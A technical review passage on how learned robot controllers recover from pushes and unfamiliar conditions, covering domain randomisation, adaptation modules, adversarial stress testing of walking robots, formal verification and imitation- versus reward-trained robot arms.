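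Valkyrie is NASA's humanoid robot, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 137 kilograms. In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to keep a simulated Valkyrie standing. In one test they applied an impulse of 108 newton-seconds to its shin, equivalent to 1,080 newtons for a tenth of a second. Training had not included any pushes to the legs. The robot took six steps and came to rest, although the researchers had not programmed it to step.

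Twenty-five times a second, the policy receives 47 measurements, including the joint angles, the tilt and velocity of the pelvis, and the forces under the feet. It outputs target angles for 11 joints in the torso and legs, and a separate controller converts these into torques. The reward is highest when the robot stands upright with its weight centred and evenly shared between its feet. The reward function penalizes using power, lifting both feet at once, and touching the ground with anything but the feet.

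The reward also includes a target speed based on the *capture point*, the place where the robot would have to step to come to a complete stop:

capture point = position of centre of mass + speed × √(height of centre of mass / gravity).

Valkyrie's centre of mass is 1.1 metres high, so the square root of height divided by gravitational acceleration is about 0.33 seconds. A push of 108 newton-seconds at the centre of mass would give the robot a speed of 0.79 metres per second and move the capture point by 26 centimetres. Its feet extend only 13 centimetres in front of and behind the centre of mass, so by this calculation it would have to step. The largest push it could absorb without stepping is about 53 newton-seconds from the front or back, and 78 from the side.

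Yang and colleagues used this calculation to choose the training pushes. Every five seconds they pushed the pelvis in a random horizontal direction, with an impulse between half and twice the 53 newton-second limit. Many of these pushes were strong enough to make stepping useful, so the policy could learn to step from them. The shin test pushed the robot in a new place, but the size of the push was hardly new, since training went up to 106 newton-seconds.

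| Disturbance | Largest survived | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Push on pelvis, front or back | 240 Ns | 26.5 to 106 Ns |
| Push on pelvis, side | 78 Ns | 26.5 to 106 Ns |
| Push on upper torso | 120 Ns | None |
| Push on thigh | 108 Ns | None |
| Push on shin | 108 Ns | None |
| Drop onto both feet | 0.55 m | None |

The robot's recovery from a push of 240 newton-seconds is better evidence that it can handle disturbances of a new size, since that push was more than twice the largest in training. It took eight steps before standing still. However, it could not withstand the strongest pushes from the side that it had trained on. Its supporting leg blocked the other leg from stepping across, and jumping sideways would have lowered the reward by producing high speeds.

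The steps almost certainly came from feedback. The policy has no clock or memory, so its commands change only when its observations change. A robot that was standing still could start stepping only because the push had changed those observations. This reasoning doesn't work for a robot that is already walking, because it would have taken steps anyway.

Yang et al. ran all of these tests in simulation and did not test the policy on a real Valkyrie. They limited the simulated motors to the real robot's strength, and the largest push drove the knee and ankle motors to those limits.

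### Training a present-day walking policy

Yang and colleagues needed two days of training on one ordinary processor. Graphics processors can now simulate thousands of robots at once. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 8,192 simulated copies of a four-legged robot in about 11 minutes, using one consumer graphics card.

The simulated copies usually differ from one another. Cha, Cha and colleagues give typical ranges for a 100-kilogram humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026). They vary friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40% in either direction and motor strength by up to 20%, and they delay commands by up to 10 milliseconds. They also push the robot every four seconds by setting its horizontal velocity to a random value of up to 0.5 metres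 per second.

A simulator contains exact values for friction, load and the body's velocity, which a real robot often cannot measure. In *teacher-student* training, a teacher policy receives these values and learns by trial and error. A student policy learns to match the teacher using only what the real sensors can measure, usually with a short history of those measurements. The student therefore imitates behavior that the teacher learned from reward rather than from human demonstrations.

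### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik introduced an influential version of this idea, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), in 2021. Training has two stages:

1. An encoder compresses the hidden information, such as load, friction and motor strength, into a short list of numbers. The policy receives this list along with its ordinary observations, and reward trains the encoder and the policy together.
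2. A second network, the adaptation module, receives only the robot's recent observations and actions. It learns to predict the list. The simulator provides the correct answers, so this stage doesn't need a reward.

On the real robot, the policy uses the module's prediction instead of the list of simulator settings, so it can adapt without changing its network weights. The module is trained directly to estimate those settings, whereas the robot hand's memory learned from reward alone.

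The scalar system can show what happens outside the training range. Let m be the strength of the motor:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + m·u(t).

Suppose training varies m between 0.5 and 1.5, and the policy learns a gain of 0.7 divided by the estimated strength. If the estimate is right, the state halves at each step. The module can calculate m from the last step, but suppose it never predicts a value below 0.5 because its training included none.

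| Real motor strength | Predicted strength | Gain | State multiplied at each step by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.06 |

At a strength of 0.2, the prediction is wrong, but the controller still recovers, slowly. At 0.1, the error grows. Without adaptation, the fixed gain of 0.7 would fail below 0.29, so the module lets the controller recover well outside the training range, but not at every strength. A real network could make much worse predictions outside its training range than this one.

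In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested RMA on a simulated two-legged robot with a 15-kilogram load and, separately, on a slippery floor. Both conditions were within its training range, which included loads of up to 20 kilograms and even slipperier floors. The test consisted of ten-second segments, each with a new walking command. RMA completed 70% of them with the load, though this result varied greatly between training runs, and 95% on the slippery floor. An ordinary policy trained on the same ranges walked on its knees in a deep crouch, which the researchers counted as failure every time. RMA's advantage here is that it can adjust to each condition instead of using one cautious gait for all of them.

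### Why a filmed kick is rarely new in kind

Videos of robots recovering from kicks rarely show what happened in training. Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid for about 983 million simulation steps, or 91 days of walking at 125 steps a second. With a push every four seconds, that comes to roughly two million pushes. A shove of ordinary strength is therefore unlikely to be meaningfully new to the policy.

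The same shove can also be within the training range for one robot and outside it for another. A force of 200 newtons for a fifth of a second would change the velocity of a 100-kilogram humanoid by about 0.4 metres per second, which is inside the range that Cha and colleagues used. The same force would change a 19-kilogram robot's velocity by 2.1 metres per second, far outside that range. Viewers can't tell from a video alone whether a shove was outside the training range, or how much of the recovery came from the body's mechanics rather than the policy.

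Gravel, grass and wet concrete may give a policy without cameras much the same sensor readings as the varied friction and bumps of the simulator, even though they look very different. To count a recovery on one of these surfaces as evidence that the controller can handle conditions it didn't train on, we would need the ranges of friction and terrain used in training, a measurement of the disturbance and the number of failed attempts.

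### Wet vinyl and a lunar slope

Naik and colleagues come closer to this standard. They compared policies with different training ranges on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, running each policy ten times in each condition.

Their first comparison was on a wet vinyl sheet, which they used to imitate ice. One policy had trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0, and the other with values from 0.6 to 1.0. While walking forwards, the first fell in three trials and the second in none. That difference could be luck, because if both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would belong to the first about one time in ten. They do not give the sheet's friction coefficient, so it is also unclear whether it was within the second policy's training range.

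They then took three policies to an indoor facility that imitates the Moon's surface. On flat ground there, all three did about equally well, including one trained without any randomisation. The policies performed differently when walking across the side of an incline.

| Policy | Slopes in training | Walking across the incline |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | None | Fell in nine of ten trials |
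| Varied friction and body | None | Fell in some trials, succeeded in others |
| Varied slopes | Up to 20 degrees | Crossed, or stopped partway |

The second policy had never trained on a slope, yet it did better on one than the policy without randomisation. Training with varied friction and body measurements apparently helped it tolerate a new kind of disturbance, though not reliably.

The third policy had practised on slopes, so its success is less surprising. In some trials it stopped on the incline and stayed there. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to stop in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling. A test that counts only falls would record these trials as successes, even though the robot was no longer following its command to walk forwards. The policy also trained for 350 million steps, compared with 250 million for the varied-friction policy, so slopes were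 not the only difference between them.

### Randomising torques on a humanoid

As with the robot hand, ordinary domain randomisation leaves out some physical effects. For example, many simulators have no setting for a slightly springy joint, or cannot change the softness of the ground during training. Cha and colleagues designed a method to get around this limit.

They start from the fact that changing a simulator setting has the same effect as keeping the setting fixed and adding some extra torque at the joints. In the equation of motion,

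M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_motor + τ_extra,

q is the list of joint positions, M describes how hard the body is to accelerate, C covers other effects of motion, G is gravity and τ_contact comes from contact with the ground. Making a leg heavier, for instance, is equivalent to adding a torque that opposes its acceleration, along with a change in the effect of gravity. A springy joint is equivalent to a torque that depends on the joint's angle. If the simulator has no equation for the spring, randomising its settings will never produce that torque.

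Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque directly. At the start of each run, they create a small neural network with random weights. At every step, the network receives the state s of the robot and produces an extra torque for each joint:

τ_extra = 50 tanh(network(s)) newton-metres.

The tanh function keeps each torque between −50 and 50. The random network also pushes on the robot's body with forces of up to 80 newtons. The network's weights stay fixed during the run, so the effect is something like giving the robot strange but consistent physics. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torque, because the policy otherwise fails to learn a proper gait. The random network replaces all the usual randomisation except the varied delay.

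The researchers compared the method with ordinary domain randomisation and with an older method that adds random torques regardless of the robot's state. They trained three policies with each method, in separate runs. All three methods worked on the real humanoid, TOCABI, on a laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted different feet, which added 3 kilograms each, attached extra batteries and had the robot walk on a 6-centimetre-thick gym mat.

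All three policies with ordinary randomisation fell. Some policies trained with the older torque method fell or veered badly off course. All three policies trained with the new method crossed the mat. In a simulated version with soft, rough ground and altered feet, the policies with ordinary randomisation fell within six seconds, while those trained with the new method kept walking for the full minute.

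The results differed when the researchers only widened the simulator's usual ranges. The next table shows the percentage of 2,048 simulated robots that succeeded in a 20-second walk with pushes and sensor noise.

| Training method | Ordinary ranges | Ranges 10% wider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random torques, independent of state | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Random torques, dependent on state | 99.7% | 98.4% |

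Policies trained with ordinary randomisation lost less than five points of success when familiar quantities went slightly beyond their training range, but all of them fell on the soft mat. How well they handled new values of a familiar quantity was therefore a poor guide to how well they handled a new kind of disturbance. The first column was a harder test for the new method, whose policies had not trained with varied friction, varied mass or sudden pushes, but they still did better than the policies that had.

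The comparison policies may have been easy to beat. In a second simulator, without any disturbance, the policies with ordinary randomisation averaged 0.42 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8, while the new ones averaged 0.83. The real test also combined the mat, the feet and the added weight, so we can't tell which of them caused the falls. And although no policy had trained on a soft mat, some of the random networks may have produced torques resembling its effects, so the mat may have differed less from the training conditions than it appears.

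### Pushes beyond the range on another humanoid

In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) tested how well a policy controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, recovers from pushes of different strengths. The policy receives the last second of observations and was trained with pushes of 50 to 200 newtons on the torso. It recovered in 79% of test runs at 200 newtons and in 68% at both 250 and 300. On these figures, performance declined gradually beyond the training range.

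However, the test pushes also lasted longer than the training pushes, at a tenth of a second instead of one control step (a fiftieth of a second). Taken literally, these figures mean that even the weakest test push delivered 5 newton-seconds, more than the 4 delivered by the strongest training push. Every test would then have been outside the training range in impulse, and 200 newtons would not be the meaningful boundary.

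Other results are hard to interpret. Liu states that the policy trained only on an open floor and then recovered every time near walls, but also describes a version of the training with randomly placed walls. The policy recovered in 75.5% of runs with a heavier upper body, but in 99% when a slippery floor and delayed commands were added to the same extra weight. That was better than with no changes. Liu suggests that the policy can identify what has changed more easily when several things change together, but does not test this. Liu also does not compare the policy with another one, so these results are weak evidence for recovery beyond the training range.

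### A heavy load and an oiled floor

Dai and colleagues instead dealt with conditions outside the training range by retraining the policy. Their robot, TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and balances on two feet that are little more than points. The original policy had trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients of at least 0.4. It failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load, about 80% of the robot's weight, and every trial on a plastic sheet covered in oil.

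They then adapted the policy to each condition separately:

1. During the original training, a second network had learned to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. This gave them a learned substitute for the simulator.
2. They ran 20 different versions of the policy on the real robot in the new condition and collected about 30 minutes of data.
3. They used the data to correct the predictions of the second network.
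4. They continued training the policy by trial and error inside the corrected network, without using the real robot. They subtracted reward in situations where the network's predictions were uncertain.

The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil, but by then neither condition was new to it. The evidence about unseen disturbances therefore comes from the original policy's failures. The later successes show that half an hour of suitable data can be enough to learn a new condition.

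The data had to come from many policies to cover enough states. When trained on data from a single policy, the second network predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the full simulator. In a simulated test, Dai and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the number of policies that produced it. The retrained policy's normalised reward was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

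They also used the same kind of data to estimate the load or the friction, then trained a policy in an ordinary simulator with the estimated value. In simulation, this had a 96% success rate for the load. On the slippery floor, it estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy never succeeded, which suggests that adapting to a wrong estimate may be no better than not adapting.

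### A hip reflex in a simulated quadruped

None of these tests on real robots separates the effect of the policy's reactions from the effects of a steady gait or springy joints. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in simulation by pushing a walking robot while silencing parts of its neural network (*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*).

The robot was a simulated ANYmal, which has four legs. Its policy commanded joint torques directly, so no separate controller pulled the joints back towards target angles. The researchers trained four policies, with and without rough terrain and with and without random pushes. They then pushed the robot sideways under each policy for 80 milliseconds, with a force 3.5 times its weight, at different moments in its stride.

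| Rough terrain in training | Pushes in training | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | No | 3.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 54.1% |

Training on slopes and stairs helped the robot recover from pushes, even when it was never pushed in training, but training with pushes on flat ground did not help. Under a weaker push of twice the robot's weight, the policy trained on rough terrain without pushes recovered 91% of the time, while the policy trained on flat ground without pushes almost never recovered.

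Rush and colleagues attribute this to training on stairs. A robot learning to climb them often loses its balance, so the policy practises regaining it. On flat ground, the robot is much less likely to lose its balance, even with occasional pushes. The cause of the disturbance was new, but the policy had probably encountered many of the resulting states in training, as had Rajeswaran and colleagues' walkers that started on the ground.

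The training pushes never exceeded 0.24 times the robot's weight in any one direction. The test force was almost 15 times as large, but that ratio exaggerates how far the test went beyond training. The training pushes lasted a second on average, more than 12 times as long as the test push. A one-second push at the maximum training force delivers an impulse of 0.24 body-weight seconds, not far below the 0.28 of the test push. The two pushes are still very different for the robot, which can lean against a weak push but has little time to react to a strong one.

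After the push, the robot with the most robust policy rapidly swung its right hind leg outwards, reaching a hip angle of 150 degrees, and the foot landed far enough to the side to stop the fall. In a robot trained on terrain without pushes, the hip stopped at about 100 degrees and the robot fell.

To find out what drove this movement, the researchers replaced individual network inputs with their average values from normal walking. They applied the push at a moment in the stride when the intact policy always recovered in this experiment.

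| Silenced input | Effect on ordinary walking | Recovery rate after push |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| Sideways speed | More sideways slipping | 0% |
| Speed of rolling sideways | None visible | 12% |
| Angle of roll | None visible | 55% |
| Forward speed | Walked faster | 78% |
| Speed of pitching forwards or backwards | None visible | 99% |

The second silenced input, how fast the robot's body was rolling, is the most informative. Without it, the robot still walked normally but usually fell after the push, so its gait and mechanics were not enough for recovery. This is direct evidence that the policy had learned to use the observation as feedback. The test also avoids the usual weakness of frozen-observation tests, because removing the input did not disrupt ordinary walking.

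The researchers also estimated how much each input contributed to the hip torque at each moment by multiplying the input's value by the torque's sensitivity to small changes in it. Sideways speed contributed strongly to the hip's first movement, and roll angle contributed later. They applied the same calculation to the 128 output units of the network's memory layer and identified four that changed most after a push. Silencing those four lowered the recovery rate from 100% to 42%.

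A different search silenced random groups of memory cells and found seven cells that were most often involved in failed recoveries. Silencing all seven lowered recovery to 3%, whereas silencing cells at random had a similar effect only when nearly all 128 were silent. Only two of the seven had stood out in the calculation for the hip, so recovery involved more than swinging the leg. The evidence from these cells is less direct than that from the roll speed, because silencing them might also have disturbed ordinary walking.

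The study shows that this policy recovered by reacting to what it sensed, even under a much stronger force than any in training. However, the study covers only one simulated robot and mainly one sideways push, and the reflex depended heavily on timing. The policy recovered in 98% of trials when the push came as the left front and right hind feet landed, but in 5% when it came 200 milliseconds later.

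## A search for the disturbances that make a walking robot fall

Because the simulated ANYmal's recovery depended so heavily on the timing of the push, pushing it at random moments would measure only its average recovery. Finding the worst case requires a search for the timings, directions and combinations of disturbances that do the most harm. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to do this search. They used it against two walking policies for ANYmal, one of which had served in a winning entry to a competition for underground robots.

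### Random pushes and chosen pushes

Random tests measure *average-case* robustness, which is how often a policy recovers from disturbances drawn at random from some range. *Worst-case* robustness depends on how the policy handles the most harmful disturbance in that range, which may be a sequence of pushes that each build on the one before.

The two can differ greatly, even in the scalar system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). A controller with a gain of 2.15 instead of 0.7 overcorrects. Without pushes, the state is multiplied by −0.95 at each step, so it alternates between positive and negative and slowly shrinks toward zero. In this example, a push of at most 0.1 is added at every step, and the system falls if the state gets further than 1.5 from zero.

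- A constant push of 0.1 never moves the state further than 0.1, because each swing largely undoes the effect of the last push.
- Pushes of 0.1 in random directions partly cancel out, and the state's standard deviation settles near 0.32. A thousand runs of 50 steps would most likely contain no fall.
- Pushes of 0.1 that always go the way the state is swinging add up, as on a playground swing. The state passes 1.5 after 28 steps and approaches 2.

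No sequence of pushes this small can take the state beyond 2. With the proper gain of 0.7, the limit is 0.2. Such limits are harder to calculate for a robot with a neural-network policy, so Shi and colleagues searched for harmful sequences by trial and error.

### Training the adversary

Their adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a new disturbance at every control step. It loses a point for each step that the robot stays up. Because falls are rare at first, it also earns smaller rewards for tilting the robot's body, shaking it or overloading its motors.

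An adversary trained on the reverse of the walking policy's reward learned to make the robot walk badly, for example at the wrong speed, but not to make it fall.

A force of 10,000 newtons will knock over any 50-kilogram robot, so a fall caused by an adversary with unlimited strength would not reveal a weakness in the controller. The researchers therefore limited the size of each disturbance and, for the more advanced policy, how fast it could change. They also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output vary more smoothly. Without this penalty, the adversary switched rapidly between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

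### A simple policy

The first target was a small network that walks without cameras and had apparently trained without random pushes. In simulation, Shi and colleagues commanded the robot to walk forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second and pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They tried four standard tests:

1. a constant push of random size and direction
2. random pushes that change every two seconds
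3. pushes of maximum strength that change direction at random every two seconds
4. a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

Part of the difference may be that the adversary could change its push at every control step, while the random pushes in the standard tests changed less often. The researchers also trained a similar policy with faster random pushes, which changed five times a second and reached up to 100 newtons. This policy withstood stronger attacks than one without the training, but an adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall.

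One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to knock over the simple policy with joysticks. They had the same force limit and could also change the robot's sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that was limited to five changes a second and had no access to the joint sensors took 1.38 seconds, or about seven decisions. The result shows that the policy's weaknesses were not obvious, but it is weak evidence of what a determined expert could do, because each volunteer had only five minutes.

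### The policy from the Subterranean Challenge

The second policy is much more capable. It senses the height of the ground around it, has a memory, and helped team CERBERUS succeed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where robots explore tunnels and caves. It rarely fails in the field. The adversary could interfere with it in three ways.

| What the adversary changed | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and 0.5 radians per second of turning |
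| Reported orientation of the body | Error of 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons in each direction |

Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second control step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

None of the three types of disturbance alone made the robot fall, but every combination of them did. A policy that handles each disturbance separately may therefore fail when they occur together.

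The researchers could not reproduce the forces accurately on the real robot, so they used only the commands and the orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. They stopped the real run just before the fall to protect the hardware. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both. This second test covered only a weaker version of the same attack, and an adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

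When the policy receives a false orientation, it corrects a tilt that isn't there, much as small errors in prediction can destabilise Doyle's otherwise optimal controller. The weakness isn't limited to trained policies. In simulation, the same method also made a robot fall under a conventional controller, which plans movements with an explicit model of the robot.

### Training against the adversary

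Shi and colleagues then continued training the Subterranean Challenge policy. A simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because too many falls can make a policy overcautious.

A newly trained adversary could not make the improved policy fall. The researchers raised the limit on orientation errors to 5 degrees, and the attack still failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator added further disturbances. The improved policy also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy had quickly lost its balance. Its ordinary walking hardly changed, since the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on four kinds of terrain.

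After training against one adversary, the simple policy was still vulnerable to another. The first adversary could push sideways in only one direction. The second could push both ways, and it defeated the retrained policy mainly by pushing in the direction the first could not. In another experiment, the original training included random forces roughly along the robot's length but none from the side. The first adversary exposed a weakness to pushes to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted those better, but a second adversary exposed a remaining weakness to pushes to the right. Another round of training improved its resistance to pushes in both directions.

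Each adversary tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, so training against it may repair one weakness and leave others. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful sequence exists, because the search may have missed it, as happened with the adversary trained on the reversed reward. The researchers did not attack the policy's 208 measurements of ground height, and they do not guarantee that their method finds every weakness.

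### How much the worst case matters

If a robot never falls in 1,000 random trials, its probability of falling under disturbances drawn in the same way is below about 0.3% (30 falls in 10,000 trials), with 95% confidence. The trials set no limit on the probability of a fall under disturbances drawn in a different way, such as those the adversary chose.

One could reply that the worst case hardly matters because nothing in ordinary use watches the robot and picks the most harmful disturbance. In the scalar example, random pushes almost never line up in a way that causes a fall.

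Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that their attacks are realistic. They compared the real robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and such errors usually grow on rough or slippery ground, so orientation errors as large as the adversary's do occur. The researchers did not measure how often these errors occur in a harmful sequence or coincide with the wrong commands. Some combinations may be more common than chance would suggest, because a slip both disturbs the robot's feet and worsens its orientation estimate. In simulation, foot forces and orientation errors together were enough to cause a fall.

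Another approach, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), trains an adversary to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Its developers used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions, and found several kinds of near mid-air collision. Their results contributed to the certification of ACAS X.

*Importance sampling* estimates how often failures occur. It tests dangerous conditions more often than they arise in practice and gives each failure correspondingly less weight. If a condition appears 100 times as often in the tests as in practice, each failure under it counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives guarantees for such estimates from a limited number of tests. Both methods need a model of how often each disturbance occurs in practice. For a walking robot,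 the model would have to include how pushes, sensor errors and commands occur together.

### Newer adversaries for walking robots

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary receives a small penalty for every step on which it interferes, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable, for example when the robot moves from flat ground onto stairs. The adversary's disturbances had the same limits as the random ones. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in simulation.

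| Training | Random disturbances | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The second row clearly shows high average-case robustness and very poor worst-case robustness. The 95.7% is harder to interpret because it isn't clear that the researchers trained a new adversary against the finished policy. It may mostly show that the policy had learned to handle a familiar adversary.

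The trials on the real robot are better evidence that the training was useful. Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five terrains: slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of its 100 attempts, and the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64. No adversary interfered in these trials, so adversarial training also helped on ordinary terrain. Some of the gain could come from extra training, since the adversarial stage started from an already trained policy.

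Zhang and colleagues also found that, as the limits on the adversary's disturbances increased, policies trained against an adversary that interfered all the time did worse in undisturbed walking than the policy trained with random disturbances. Adversaries that interfered only at vulnerable moments caused a smaller decline.

*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that, on a different two-legged robot, a policy trained without adversarial training succeeded only 12% of the time at the highest level of noise in its commands. Adversarial training greatly improved the success rate and widened the range of pushes the robot could withstand.

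*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter test on simulated bodies, in which the researchers freeze the finished policy and then train a new adversary against it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) instead estimates worst-case performance from runs that ordinary training has already collected. It reports that its method trained faster than other robustness methods and had the highest worst-case scores on its benchmarks, measured against a large population of adversaries.

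ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, uses a milder form of search. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) note that policies with good average performance can still have rare, serious failures. They train a network to predict how much unsafe behaviour, such as severe tilting or hitting a shin on a step, will follow from each state. They then train the policy more often in the conditions where the network predicts the most unsafe behaviour. The reward stays the same, and only the mix of states the policy trains in changes.

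In simulation on fairly difficult terrain, this lowered the failure rate from 6.2% with the best alternative to 4.8%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. On the real ANYmal, it cut shin collisions by 63%, and collisions fell in all three pairs of training runs.

### Proving that a policy recovers

*Formal verification* is an attempt to prove, within stated limits, that a policy has no failures. In the earlier scalar system, with the proper gain of 0.7 and a motor that can't push harder than 0.7, any state between −3.5 and 3.5 is followed by one closer to zero, so every run that starts there returns to zero. If the system is also pushed by up to 0.1 at every step, the same reasoning shows that every run starting between −3 and 3 settles to within 0.2 of zero, whatever the sequence of pushes.

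The distance from zero is here a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. For more complicated systems, researchers can train a neural network to compute V. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines the certified region as all states where V is below some value c. This value must be small enough that the whole region lies where a verifier has proved that V falls. The certified region is then proven to be part of the policy's recovery region.

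Checking V in a million sample states would not prove that it always falls, because it might rise in a state between them, so the verifier has to calculate bounds on the network's output across whole blocks of states. A related method, *reachability analysis*, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), much recent work uses it because it handles larger systems better, though it is less general.

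The systems are still small. One test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to prove the stability of a quadcopter that moves in two dimensions. A small neural network approximates the quadcopter's physics, so a proof applies to that approximation, not directly to a real quadcopter. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a proof for a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables.

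As a policy's network grows, the calculated sets become much larger than the true ones and may include a fall that could never happen. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability analysis at networks with hundreds of neurons. The robot hand's policy has 1,024 units in its memory layer alone. For planners with millions of neurons, the paper leaves the planner unverified and has a small, verified controller follow the planned path.

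Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, claim a certificate for a real four-legged robot. They train the policy alongside a second network that measures the distance between two runs, and penalise both when this distance does not shrink fast enough. In a wind tunnel, the robot did a handstand and stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although it had trained without wind.

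The certificate is much weaker than this suggests. It covers only states that the policy explored in training, and it holds only if the robot never leaves them. It also requires the robot's motion to obey smooth equations, which is doubtful when a foot hits the ground. The proof also appears to contain a sign error. Faster convergence should be harder to prove, but the final formula subtracts the required rate instead of adding it, so a designer could satisfy the theorem by demanding a faster rate. The reported failure rate on a moving platform is 10% in the text but zero in the table. The wind tests are better evidence of recovery from an unseen disturbance, but Zinage and colleagues report no results for other policies in the same wind.

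## Robot arms trained by imitation and by reward

The walkers, robot hands and legged robots in the previous sections learned mainly from reward, so tests of them can't show whether imitation would have done worse. Robot arms allow a more direct comparison because researchers now often train the same neural network by both imitation and reward. Many of these networks are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", into arm movements.

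OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), is built around a language model with seven billion parameters. At each step it receives the instruction and one camera image, with no memory of earlier images. It then generates each number in the arm's next command as it would a word, choosing from 256 possible values. Developers usually train VLAs on large collections of robot demonstrations, then adapt them to a particular task with more demonstrations.

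Imitation gives a policy few examples of how to correct a big mistake, because good demonstrators rarely make one. Suppose a policy trained this way makes a mistake in 1% of steps and then stays off course for the rest of the run because it has no example to copy. It would spend an average of about 11 steps off course in a run of 50, and about 37 in a run of 100. If it could correct each mistake within a step, the averages would be 0.5 and 1. A policy trained on reward makes its own mistakes during training and gets more reward when it corrects them, so it should be better at recovering.

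### One model trained in two ways

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenVLA in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a yellow plate. For each training run, the simulator chose one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and placed the object and plate at random within a rectangle. The arm always started in the same pose.

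The demonstrations for imitation came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Liu et al. tried sets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that number for the comparison. For reward training they used PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate.

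On unseen objects and tables, the reward-trained model did 42.6% better than the imitation-trained one. Liu and colleagues describe the two models as comparable under training conditions, but in their detailed results the imitation-trained model succeeded 78.1% of the time and the reward-trained model 93.8%. Some of the reward-trained model's lead under other conditions may therefore come from being better at the task in general. To allow for this, the last two columns of the table show how much of its normal success rate each model kept.

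| Test | Imitation | Reward | Kept by imitation | Kept by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| New tables | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New positions of object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting poses of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the run | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

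Reward training did not make the arms any better at handling an unfamiliar table. It helped most when the arm or the object was in an unexpected place, where one would expect practice at correcting errors to matter.

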